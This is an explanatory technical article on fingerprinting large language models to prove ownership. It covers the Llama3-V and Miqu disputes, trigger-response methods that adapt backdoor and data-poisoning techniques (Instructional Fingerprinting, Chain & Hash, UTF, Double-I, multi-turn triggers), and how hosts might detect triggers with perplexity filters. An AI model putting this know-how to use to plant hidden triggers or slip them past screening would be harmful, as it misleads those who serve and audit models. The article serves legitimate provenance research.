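# Invasive and latent fingerprinting of language models: the trade-off between stealth and robustness

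## What a model fingerprint is and what it must withstand

A model fingerprint is a property of a language model, planted or already present, that lets the model's owner recognize copies and derivatives of it. The owner is the developer who claims the model. The host is the party that serves a possible copy, and the suspect model is the possible copy being tested. Owners want such a test because a large language model is expensive to make but easy to copy. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training Meta's LLaMA took 2,048 processors 23 days. Anyone who has the finished weights can duplicate them like any other file.

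Some fingerprinting methods train the model to give a set answer to a secret input, called the trigger. Others look for traces of memorized text in the probabilities the model assigns. Triggers that survive retraining tend to look unnatural, so the model's host can screen them out. Much of the research on the second kind of method examines how far it avoids this problem.

### Two disputed models

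In late May 2024 a team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text, and claimed that $500 was enough to train a rival to OpenAI's GPT-4V. Social media users soon noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). One of them, pzc163, listed the similarities on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, and MiniCPM's developers replied in the same thread with their own checks.

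Llama3-V's weights ran on MiniCPM's code once the investigators had renamed the parameters. Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua bamboo characters, a script from China's Warring States period, though the MiniCPM team had scanned and annotated them itself and had not yet published the data. On 1,000 images, the two models gave the same prediction 87% of the time, whereas the other Llama-3-based models compared had no overlap. MiniCPM made 236 mistakes and Llama3-V made 194, with 182 in common. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the two undergraduates had already conceded that their architecture was "very similar". They apologized on 3 June and withdrew the model, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024).

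The bamboo characters served as a fingerprint by luck. Nobody had planted them as proof of ownership, but the ability to read them was rare and the training data had never been released. The investigators also had Llama3-V's weights, so they could run the renaming test.

In the other case, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. It used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral and scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The public confirmation was Mensch's statement, with no published test of the watermark. Mensch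 added that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, so a test for descent from Meta's model might well have come out positive too, and more than one developer can have a claim on the same derivative.

Both models were on a public site where anyone could download them. When the host instead keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, the owner can do little except send queries and read the answers. The owner wants to establish descent. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, consider a suspect to be derived from a source model if it has inherited a substantial portion of the source's learned parameters, and with them its behavior. Finding a suspect is a separate step that comes before fingerprinting and may start from a similar parameter count or suspiciously similar performance.

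### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The serving software then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can produce different answers even though the model's probabilities stay the same.

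The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the ones before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where $x^{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. The loss is the same number with its sign reversed, so a text that the model finds likely has a low loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

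$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.2. Their product is 0.00005, so the total loss, in natural logarithms, is about 9.9, or 1.98 per token. The perplexity is the exponential of 1.98, roughly 7.2, which means the model was about as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely tokens at every step. If a strange token with a probability of 0.0001 replaces the fourth token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 25. A trigger may consist almost entirely of such tokens.

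A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) measured the average perplexity of everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset as 124 with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but 48 with a version of LLaMA 3. A host that uses a perplexity filter to refuse inputs above some threshold therefore has to set that threshold for its own scoring model.

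### What a host can change

Most hosts modify a model before serving it. The most common change is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices instead. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, and quantization stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Miqu-1-70b was already quantized when it surfaced.

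Shao and colleagues add distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Distillation doesn't fit their definition of descent well, since a student trained from scratch would inherit its teacher's behavior but none of its parameters.

A host can also interfere with a model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. It can put standing instructions (a system prompt) before each query, add retrieved documents as context, have a small model reword the query, or refuse queries that look odd. It can also change the sampling settings or add noise to the scores used to choose the next token. Any of these may stop a fingerprint from showing, even though it remains in the weights.

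Most of this is ordinary engineering, and a host may damage a fingerprint without knowing that it exists. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, ask for separate tests of unintentional damage and deliberate removal. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, criticize evaluations for mostly covering unintentional damage, such as that from routine fine-tuning or a new system prompt. Surviving those changes does not show that a fingerprint can withstand a host who is trying to remove it.

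### How much the owner can see

Researchers classify fingerprinting methods by what the owner can observe of the suspect model. White-box access gives the owner the weights, gray-box access gives the output text and token probabilities, and black-box access gives only the output text.

Even with white-box access, a plain comparison of weights does not reliably show whether one model derives from another. *Instructional Fingerprinting* gives the average distance between the weights of LLaMA 2 7B and those of various other models. One true derivative lay at 1.5 and another at 189, while three models that did not descend from LLaMA 2 lay between 115 and 145, so no cut-off separates the two groups. Later white-box methods use quantities that fine-tuning tends to preserve, which helps, but an owner can use these methods only with access to the suspect model's weights.

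The boundary between gray-box and black-box access varies from paper to paper. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes output probabilities in what a black-box auditor observes, and Shao and colleagues likewise list methods that use them as black-box. Nasery and colleagues classify a method as gray-box if it uses the model's raw scores. The difference matters in practice because a host can return text but withhold the probabilities, and a "black-box" method that relies on them then cannot work.

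Using probabilities does not always require gray-box access, however, because they can come from models that the owner controls. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collect ordinary text answers from the suspect and score them token by token with the owner's model and several unrelated public models. A trained classifier is then used to judge whether the suspect is closer to the owner's model than to the others. With the threshold set to flag 3% of independent models wrongly, the method caught every derivative of Qwen2.5-7B but only 54% of those of Llama-3.1-8B.

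### What counts as a good fingerprint

Five criteria recur, under names that overlap badly.

| Criterion | Requirement | Also found as |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The fingerprint leaves the model's ordinary performance intact | |
| Effectiveness | The test recognizes the fingerprinted model before anyone alters it | True positive rate, efficacy, even "reliability" |
| Persistence | The test still recognizes the model after fine-tuning on data unknown to the owner | "Robustness" |
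| Reliability | The test does not recognize models of other origin | Uniqueness, specificity |
| Stealthiness | A host cannot tell verification queries and their answers from ordinary traffic | "In-distribution keys" |

Robustness is best used as the broader term, meaning that a fingerprint survives any change to the model, its inputs or its outputs. Persistence is then the part of robustness that concerns only fine-tuning. *Instructional Fingerprinting* uses "robustness" differently, to include the requirement that the model not respond to inputs that merely resemble the secret one, since a host could otherwise find the trigger by guessing.

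A fingerprint must be reliable as well as effective, because a test that flags every model would detect every derivative, before and after fine-tuning, and still be worthless as evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore want detection rates reported at a fixed false-positive rate. Reliability also protects the public from an owner who might be tempted to claim a competitor's model.

Stealthiness is the hardest of the five to measure. Nasery and colleagues point out that it has no standard metric. Researchers usually use the perplexity of the query instead, but this covers at most half of the requirement. A fluent question that draws an absurd reply would pass a perplexity filter on inputs and still look suspicious to anyone who read the outputs.

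### Two questions inside "invasive versus latent"

Researchers call a fingerprint invasive if the owner planted it by changing the model's weights, and intrinsic if it was there anyway. Latent memorization is a trace of training text that shows in the probabilities a model assigns, without the model having to recite the text. People often set "invasive" against "latent" as though they were opposites, but the words answer different questions. "Invasive" is about whether anyone changed the weights to plant the fingerprint. "Latent" is about the evidence, and whether the owner reads a set answer or a pattern of probabilities. The answers combine freely:

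| | Owner reads a set answer | Owner reads a pattern of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed to plant it | Instructional Fingerprinting | EverTracer |
| Weights left alone | TRAP, ProFLingo | The method of Yang and colleagues |

Instructional Fingerprinting trains a model to answer a secret string with a fixed word. This is a trigger-response fingerprint, also called a backdoor fingerprint. EverTracer fine-tunes a model on ordinary prose and later checks the probabilities that a suspect model assigns to that prose. Its evidence is latent, but the method is still invasive because it alters the model, which may harm performance. Shao and colleagues describe TRAP and ProFLingo, which leave the weights untouched and use optimization to find a prompt that makes one particular model give a chosen answer, such as a specific number or a false statement.

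The grid leaves out white-box methods, which read the weights or internal activations, and several black-box methods that compare writing style. Yang and colleagues also divide the planted methods into pair-based ones, which store fixed queries with fixed replies, and distribution-based ones, which shift the statistics of the model's text and need no fixed pair.

### Watermarks and "memorization"

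The term "memorization-based" is confusing because papers use it for different kinds of fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues use it for trigger-response schemes, in which the model has memorized a reply to a trigger. Xu, Han and Xing use it to set EverTracer apart from those schemes. Neither use is wrong, since both kinds of model have memorized something, but a finding about "memorization-based" fingerprints in one paper may not apply to the methods given that name in another. Readers can tell the two kinds apart by checking whether the owner looks for a memorized reply when verifying the fingerprint.

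The term "watermark" is more confusing. Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for traits that nobody planted, and classify trigger-response schemes as watermarking. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, use "model fingerprinting" for both planted and unplanted methods, provided that the purpose is to identify the model. Their usage is more convenient for comparing planted and unplanted methods because it groups methods with the same purpose under one name.

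Watermarking a model's text helps establish where a passage came from, rather than where a model came from, as a fingerprint does. In the best-known design, the software that runs the model picks a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary at each step and makes tokens from that part more likely to be chosen. A detector that knows the secret rule then counts how many tokens in a passage fall in the favored parts. Such a watermark gives an owner little protection against theft, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the watermarking software. Some researchers instead train the statistical bias into the weights, so that copies of the model keep it and the text watermark can also serve as a fingerprint. Mensch's remark that the leaked Mistral model was "watermarked" could refer to either a text watermark or a fingerprint.

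## How trigger-response fingerprints are planted

An owner plants a trigger-response fingerprint by fine-tuning the model on secret inputs paired with set answers. Xu and colleagues give the general aim as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\mathrm{train}}\cup D_{\mathrm{fp}}}\ L\big(M_\theta(x),\,y\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $M$, $D_{\mathrm{fp}}$ for the fingerprint pairs, $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ for ordinary training examples and $L$ for the loss. In words, the owner looks for weights that give a low loss on the secret pairs and the ordinary examples together. The ordinary examples matter because a model trained on nothing but strange pairs can lose its other abilities.

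Designs differ mainly in what the model has to learn. In some, it memorizes specific trigger-response pairs, so the owner can later use only the triggers in the training set. In others, it learns a rule, such as answering "yes" to a certain question whenever a certain word is present, so the owner can write new triggers at any time.

### Instructional Fingerprinting, step by step

Instructional Fingerprinting was the first method of this kind for large generative models, and later researchers usually compare their methods with it. It is based on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker poisons a model's training data so that a trigger changes the model's behavior. Earlier triggers were short, such as the letters "cf" or the words "green idea nose". Generative models had trouble associating these with an answer, and further fine-tuning easily erased the association. The method's developers suspected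 that a few tokens were not enough to form a lasting association, so they made the trigger much longer and phrased it as an instruction.

The owner first makes ten keys. Each contains its own "secret", a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names, and random tokens from the model's vocabulary, followed by the word FINGERPRINT, which serves as a minimal instruction. One of the keys printed in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* starts with 明葆使顺eee兹W山pTaモ and continues in the same way for about eighty characters. All ten keys have the same answer, ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for "hedgehog".

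Ordinary users are very unlikely to type such a string, and a host would have a hard time guessing it. The whole sequence is rare, but its separate tokens are not especially rare. Tokenizers break many Chinese characters into smaller pieces, and the developers found those pieces in at least some of the datasets they later used for fine-tuning. A single key can be enough, but ten leave a margin in case fine-tuning erases some of them.

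For each key, the owner then adds five ordinary instructions with normal answers, taken from a public dataset. This makes 60 training examples, or six if the owner uses only one key. With so little data, fingerprinting LLaMA 2 13B took less than a minute on a single processor.

Finally, the owner sends each key to the trained model, normally with greedy decoding, and checks whether the answer comes back. The fingerprint success rate is the share of keys that work:

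$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x_i) = y\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ keys, $y$ is the shared answer, and the bracket is 1 if the model returns $y$ and 0 otherwise. The owner runs this check before releasing the model and again, perhaps much later, on a suspect model.

### Why the loss covers only the answer

There are two ways to train a model on a pair. One is to join the key and the answer into a single text and teach the model to predict all of it, as in pretraining. If the key has $m$ tokens and the answer has $k$, the loss is

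$$L_{\mathrm{whole}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y^t \mid x, y^{<t}).$$

The other way drops the first sum:

$$L_{\mathrm{answer}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y^t \mid x, y^{<t}).$$

With the second loss, the model still reads the entire key, but training adjusts the weights only to improve its prediction of the answer.

The developers first trained with a loss on the whole text, because language models are known to memorize passages from pretraining, which uses the same loss. When they compared this with a loss on the answer alone on LLaMA 2 7B, the answer-only loss did less harm to the model's other abilities, and the fingerprint lasted longer.

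They offer a hypothesis for each result. The secrets are pure noise, so a model trained to predict them must change a great deal without learning anything useful, which would explain the harm. The hypothesis about persistence is that the first sum includes terms such as $p(x^2 \mid x^1)$, which depend only on the opening tokens of the key. Those openings may occur in other texts, and fine-tuning on such texts can overwrite what the model has learned about them. The answer depends on the complete key, which hardly any other text contains. This second explanation is weaker because the owner supplies the key when testing a suspect, so it shouldn't matter much whether the model can still predict the key, except to the extent that both kinds of learning share the same weights.

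### The Simple and Dialogue Templates

The developers' Simple Template forms a key from only a secret and the word FINGERPRINT. Their Dialogue Template places the same kind of secret inside a conversation, which opens with a standard description of a chat between a user and a helpful assistant. The user asks the assistant to decrypt a message and hints that it is a fingerprint, and the assistant answers, "Based on my fingerprint, the message is: ハリネズミ".

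At the start of training, the loss was often above 3 with the Simple Template but only about 1 with the Dialogue Template. If these figures are averages per token, as is usual, a loss of 3 means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1 corresponds to about three. Some of the difference may come from the Dialogue Template's longer answer, since most of its words are easy to predict. Still, a model that starts closer to the target needs to change less, and the Dialogue Template was less harmful and more persistent. The developers got their best results for black-box use by combining it with full fine-tuning and the answer-only loss. The template doesn't disguise the query, because the secret in the middle is as garbled as before.

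### Three variants and what each needs

The owner also has to decide which weights to train. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The three variants treat these embeddings differently.

| Variant | What the owner trains | What the owner needs from the suspect | Effect on benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Text answers | Severe decline with the Simple Template and whole-text loss, none overall with the Dialogue Template and answer-only loss |
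| Embeddings only | The embeddings | Text answers | The worst decline of the three |
| Adapter | The embeddings and a small added module | The embedding weights | Negligible |

In the adapter variant, the added module takes the embeddings $E$ of the tokens in a key and changes them to

$$E + E\,A\,B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two small matrices that the owner trains. The owner releases the model with its altered embeddings but keeps the matrices private. To test a suspect, the owner takes its embeddings, combines them with the original versions of all the other layers, adds the private module and enters the keys.

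The host's changes to the other layers therefore don't affect the test. For example, LoRA usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, so verification still works after LoRA fine-tuning. The host also can't find a trigger by accident, because none of the keys works without the private module, even on the newly fingerprinted model. But the owner can run the test only if the host releases the weights or someone else obtains them. If the host offers only an API, the owner has to use one of the other two variants. One of these, training the embeddings alone, gave the weakest memorization of the three and did the most damage.

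### Where overfitting comes in

A model overfits when it memorizes its training examples without learning anything general from them. Developers normally try to prevent this, but the owner of a fingerprint wants it, because a model can't infer the answer "hedgehog" from a jumble of Chinese and Japanese characters and has to memorize it. The difficulty is keeping the overfitting from affecting the rest of the model's behavior.

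In the first experiments, planting the fingerprint by full fine-tuning with the Simple Template severely lowered the average score of ten models on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Training only the embeddings did even more damage, possibly because the whole change had to be made in a small share of the weights. In a later check on 24 tests, the adapter variant made almost no difference, and the improved version of full fine-tuning raised the average score. The developers think this increase may be because the ordinary examples gave the model extra practice in following instructions.

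Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Double-I Watermark*, measured how much garbled text can damage a model. They added pairs of garbled strings to a financial dataset and fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on the mixture using LoRA. A model trained on the financial data alone scored 0.446 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and 0.691 on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. With the garbled pairs added, the scores fell to 0.362 and 0.205. The experiment did not test Instructional Fingerprinting itself, because the answers were garbled as well as the keys, but it shows that mixing in plenty of ordinary data is not always enough to protect a model.

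If every jumble a model has seen in training leads to the same answer, it may also give that answer to jumbles that are not among its ten keys. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on models they had fingerprinted with Instructional Fingerprinting, using full fine-tuning. They sent each model 500 random guesses in the format of the real keys. Llama 2 7B Chat gave the secret answer to about 66% of the guesses and Vicuna 7B to 83%, while Gemma 7B never gave it. Its developers had found lower rates when they tested twelve fine-tuned models with the method's Dialogue Template. Inputs resembling the keys triggered the answer less than 1% of the time in ten of the models, and 20% and 36% of the time in the other two. Cai and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so their figures may not show Instructional Fingerprinting at its best. Still, both sets of results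 suggest that the problem varies greatly with the model and its later training.

### Chain & Hash

In Instructional Fingerprinting, the owner chooses "hedgehog" as the answer. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, instead use a cryptographic hash function to select the answers. Such a function turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from a number to a text that produces it.

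The owner writes a set $Q$ of questions, typically ten, and a list $R$ of 256 possible answers. The answers are short, everyday replies such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question $q_i$ the owner calculates

$$H_i = \mathrm{SHA\text{-}256}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R), \qquad j = H_i \bmod 256,$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and $\|$ means that the texts are joined end to end. The number $j$ is the remainder after dividing the hash by 256. It points to one of the 256 answers, and that becomes the set answer to $q_i$. Since all the questions go into every hash, rewording one of them reshuffles the answers to all the rest, which makes it hard for anyone to invent a matching set after the fact.

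The questions are either random or natural. A random question is a string of ten tokens picked from the vocabulary. For a natural question, the owner picks a topic at random and has the model write a sensible but unusual question about it. The model then learns to open its reply with the stock phrase that the hash has assigned. The answer is readable English even when the question is gibberish, because a host could easily filter out gibberish answers and because a model may produce a strange answer unprompted. Russinovich and colleagues generated 10,000 texts without a prompt from a model with an Instructional Fingerprinting trigger and found the secret answer in three of them. The answer appeared more often when they started the text with a "#".

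The training examples also vary more. Some copies of a question have two to five random tokens before and after it, so that the model learns to ignore surrounding noise. Others come with one of many system prompts written by GPT-4, because changing the system prompt can suppress a fingerprint. In a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Instructional Fingerprinting worked well with the usual prompt about being a helpful assistant, but the probability of the secret answer dropped below 4% when the prompt asked for courteous answers.

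The loss has two parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{fp}} + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first part, $L_{\mathrm{fp}}$, is the answer-only loss on the fingerprint questions. The second applies to ordinary questions and grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's, comparing the five top-scoring tokens at each step of the answer. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. Instructional Fingerprinting uses ordinary examples to show the model good answers from a public dataset, whereas here they keep the model close to its original behavior. Some of the ordinary questions are similar to the secret ones, which teaches the model to react to the specific question rather than the topic. For example, if the secret question is about Jupiter's atmosphere, a similar ordinary question is about Jupiter's weather. Training stops as soon as every secret answer has a probability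 of at least 90%, which limits overfitting.

Russinovich and colleagues tested four models with both natural and random questions. Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changed by less than 1.5%. But on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3 8B lost 6.2% with natural questions, and Phi-3 Mini lost about 3% with either kind. Planting the fingerprint also takes longer than with the simpler method. On eight processors it took from eight minutes to more than ten hours, and the time varied widely even between runs of the same setup. Llama 3 8B Instruct with random questions took just over an hour in one run and more than ten in another.

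### UTF and under-trained tokens

Cai and colleagues also used gibberish, but they built it from under-trained tokens. Every model's vocabulary contains some of these tokens, which hardly ever occurred in the model's training text. Because the model has learned little about them, an owner should be able to give them a new meaning without disturbing much else.

To find under-trained tokens, Cai and colleagues use a method by Sander Land and Max Bartolo. A model scores possible next tokens using a matrix with one row of numbers for each token. Training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that never occur, so their rows come to resemble each other. The owner takes some tokens that are certain to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, and averages their rows after removing a component the rows share. The tokens whose rows lie closest to this average, about 2% of the vocabulary, count as under-trained.

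The trigger is a random sequence of 11 to 15 under-trained tokens, and the answer is a sequence of five more. The owner trains all the model's weights on this one pair for 30 passes, with no ordinary examples. This worked on all four models that Cai and colleagues tried. When they drew the tokens from the whole vocabulary, the same training failed on Vicuna 7B and Gemma 7B, which supports the idea that under-trained tokens are easier to work with. Planting took 6 to 26 minutes, depending on the model. Instructional Fingerprinting took 25 to 50 minutes in the same tests, but its developers reported one minute for a larger model, so timings from different papers are of little use for comparison.

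Random guesses triggered the secret answer at most 5.6% of the time, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the guesses came from the entire vocabulary. A host who suspected UTF could run the same search for under-trained tokens and guess only from those, and Cai and colleagues concede that publishing the method makes a brute-force search easier. Their evidence that the method is harmless is also limited, because they show only that scores changed little on two benchmarks.

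### Double-I and distributed word patterns

Li and colleagues designed Double-I for a business that fine-tunes a model through another company's API, without access to the weights. The business can plant a fingerprint only by adding examples to its own training data. Each example has an instruction, an input and an output. The name "Double-I" refers to the instruction and the input, where the triggers go.

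In one printed example, the instruction is "(listen) Does the following sentence begin with a fruit?" and the input is a sentence about someone called Lisa. The model is trained to answer "Yes" if the letters "ms" come before the sentence, and "No" if the letters are "kp" or any other pair. The marker "(listen)" confines this behavior to questions that carry it, so an ordinary question about fruit should still get an ordinary answer. Because the model learns a rule, the owner can test a suspect model by putting "ms" before any sentence in a "(listen)" question.

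The examples with the answer "No" are needed because, when Li and colleagues left them out, the model also said "Yes" to other prefixes. Even with them, a "Yes" alone is weak evidence of a fingerprint, because the original LLaMA 1 7B said "Yes" 190 times and never "No" when asked, without any trigger, whether 200 random sentences began with a fruit. The owner therefore sends 100 inputs with the right letters and 100 with other letters and compares the replies. Every model with the fingerprint answered "Yes" to all of the first group and "No" to all of the second.

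The pattern may be less clear after the host has modified the model. In that case, Li and colleagues apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of seeing so large a difference between the groups if the letters had no influence. They accept the fingerprint only if this probability is below $10^{-8}$. The threshold of 0.05 that many scientists use would have given a false positive, because one model without any fingerprint reached $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

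Benchmark scores mostly stayed close to those of models trained without the fingerprint, and Li and colleagues call the fluctuations minor. In one large exception, the NarrativeQA score fell from 0.485 to 0.357 when they fully fine-tuned LLaMA 1 7B with a version of the fingerprint whose trigger, two dollar signs, appears only in the instruction.

### InSty and triggers spread over several turns

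A trigger rule can depend on a message's style and meaning rather than on particular letters. *DNF* (2026) describes a fingerprint in which the model gives the preset answer only if a single message is written in the style of a certain field and also carries a certain implied meaning.

InSty, which *KinGuard* (2026) credits to Zhenhua Xu, Meng Han, Xubin Yue and Wenpeng Xing, extends this to conversations. According to Xu and colleagues, the conditions on style and meaning must be met across several turns. In an invented example, a user writes the first message in the language of a legal contract and asks about storms at sea in the second. Either message alone gets a normal reply, but the two in sequence trigger the secret answer.

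A chat model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a trigger can span several messages. *CTCC* (2025) points out that this gives an owner many more possible triggers than a single message does. To plant one, the owner has to write entire training conversations, while other methods need only trigger-response pairs. Scattering special tokens over several messages would gain little, since they would still be easy to detect and break. CTCC instead uses a logical relation between turns, such as a later message that is inconsistent with an earlier one, so a host who screens each message separately never sees the complete trigger.

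The set answers usually have nothing to do with the conversation, so they can still be detected. With rules of this kind, an ordinary user may also meet the conditions by accident and receive the secret answer, a risk that long random strings avoid almost entirely.

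## How perplexity filters expose triggers

Garbled triggers are so unusual that users won't type them by accident, but this also makes them stand out. A host can recognize a jumble of scripts and stray tokens as an abnormal request without knowing which fingerprint a stolen model carries, or whether it carries one at all. If the host automatically refuses such queries, the owner never receives the set answer.

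The usual tool for detecting triggers is a perplexity filter, which fingerprinting researchers adopted from work on defending chatbots against adversarial prompts. A host would catch some high-perplexity triggers, but whether it catches others depends on how it sets up the filter. Even so, researchers often treat high perplexity as proof that a host would catch a trigger.

### Scores, thresholds and refused users

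The host places a second language model in front of the one it serves. This scoring model can be small, and researchers often use GPT-2. The host uses it to calculate the perplexity of each incoming query and passes on only those that do not exceed a threshold $\tau$. The scoring model should be separate from the served one, because a model that an owner has trained to predict both the trigger and the answer would give the trigger a low perplexity.

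To choose the threshold, the host scores a sample of ordinary queries and picks a value that few of them exceed. Some will exceed almost any value, since real users misspell words, paste in error messages and part numbers, and switch languages in mid-sentence. Two rates describe the trade:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{PPL}(x)>\tau\big],\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{PPL}(x)>\tau\big].$$

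Here $T$ is a set of triggers and $U$ is a set of ordinary queries. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggers the filter refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary queries it refuses. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the filter's true positive rate against its false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. If some threshold separates the triggers perfectly from the ordinary queries, the curve passes through the corner where the filter refuses every trigger and no ordinary query. If perplexity carries no information about which queries are triggers, the curve is a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random trigger has higher perplexity than a random ordinary query.

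A host cares mostly about how well a filter works at low false positive rates, because ordinary queries vastly outnumber triggers. Suppose a service handles a million queries a day and an owner sends ten triggers. A filter that wrongly refuses 1% of ordinary queries would block about 10,000 of them to stop those ten triggers.

The filter also has to catch nearly every trigger. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as carrying an Instructional Fingerprinting trigger if just one of eight secret queries produces the set answer. If a filter stopped each query with 90% probability, independently of the others, at least one of the eight would still get through 57% of the time. At 99%, the figure would be about 8%.

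### How ordinary words hide a strange core

Perplexity is an average over tokens, and an average can hide a few extreme values. Take again the five-token text whose tokens have the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.2, and whose perplexity is about 7. If two very strange tokens, each with a probability of 0.00001, replace the last two, the perplexity becomes

$$\left(0.2\times 0.1\times 0.25\times 0.00001\times 0.00001\right)^{-1/5}\approx 290.$$

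Now add ten ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, and suppose that they leave the other probabilities unchanged:

$$\left(0.2\times 0.1\times 0.25\times 0.00001^2\times 0.2^{10}\right)^{-1/15}\approx 19.$$

The strange tokens are as improbable as before, but they now make up two of the fifteen tokens instead of two of five. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 100 would reject the short version and accept the long one.

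The conversation that surrounds the secret in Instructional Fingerprinting's Dialogue Template probably lowers the average in the same way.

A host can respond by scoring each short stretch of a query separately and refusing the query if any stretch has too high a perplexity. The five-token core would then still score about 290, however much ordinary text surrounded it. But a long query contains many stretches, and an unusual surname or a line of code could push any of them over the threshold. The host would have to raise the threshold or refuse more queries from real users.

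### What researchers have measured

Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct to measure the average perplexity of several kinds of query. They used the public instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly to represent ordinary traffic. The table shows their rounded figures, with an added row for CTCC, the fingerprint that depends on a logical relation between conversation turns.

| Query | Scored by GPT-2 | Scored by LLaMA 3 8B Instruct |
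|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 124 | 48 |
| Dolly instructions | 173 | 166 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 245 | 1,048 |
| Chain & Hash, natural questions | 168 | 86 |
| ProFLingo, for LLaMA 2 | 5,296 | 11,249 |
| ProFLingo, for Mistral | 5,718 | 11,214 |
| EverTracer, AG News texts | 83 | 22 |
| EverTracer, XSum texts | 34 | 38 |
| CTCC | 74 | 79 |

Xu and colleagues call Chain & Hash "HashChain". The CTCC row comes from *CTCC*, which exactly repeats the figures for the instructions and the three older methods. The two papers share researchers, so their agreement does not independently confirm the measurements.

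ProFLingo's prompts score far outside the range of ordinary instructions with both scoring models. EverTracer's texts have some of the lowest scores because they are news prose, which is easier to predict than a short instruction. The natural questions in one version of Chain & Hash score between Alpaca and Dolly with both models. The other version, which uses ten random tokens, would presumably score much higher.

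The figures for Instructional Fingerprinting depend heavily on the scoring model. Its average perplexity is only 1.4 times Dolly's with GPT-2, but 6.3 times Dolly's with LLaMA 3. One reason may be how the two models split text into tokens. GPT-2 splits most Chinese and Japanese characters into several tokens, and the first token of a character makes the rest easier to predict. A character with a total probability of 0.00001 has a perplexity of 100,000 as a single token, but an average perplexity of only about 46 when split into three, because the same improbability is spread over three tokens. A newer model with more whole characters in its vocabulary would then give the same garbled key a higher perplexity.

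*FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plants a fingerprint with short natural-language triggers. The paper used a third scoring model, LLaMA 2 7B Chat, and reported the standard deviation as well as the mean.

| Query | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions, GPT-4 version | 60 | 101 |
| Dolly instructions | 26 | 113 |
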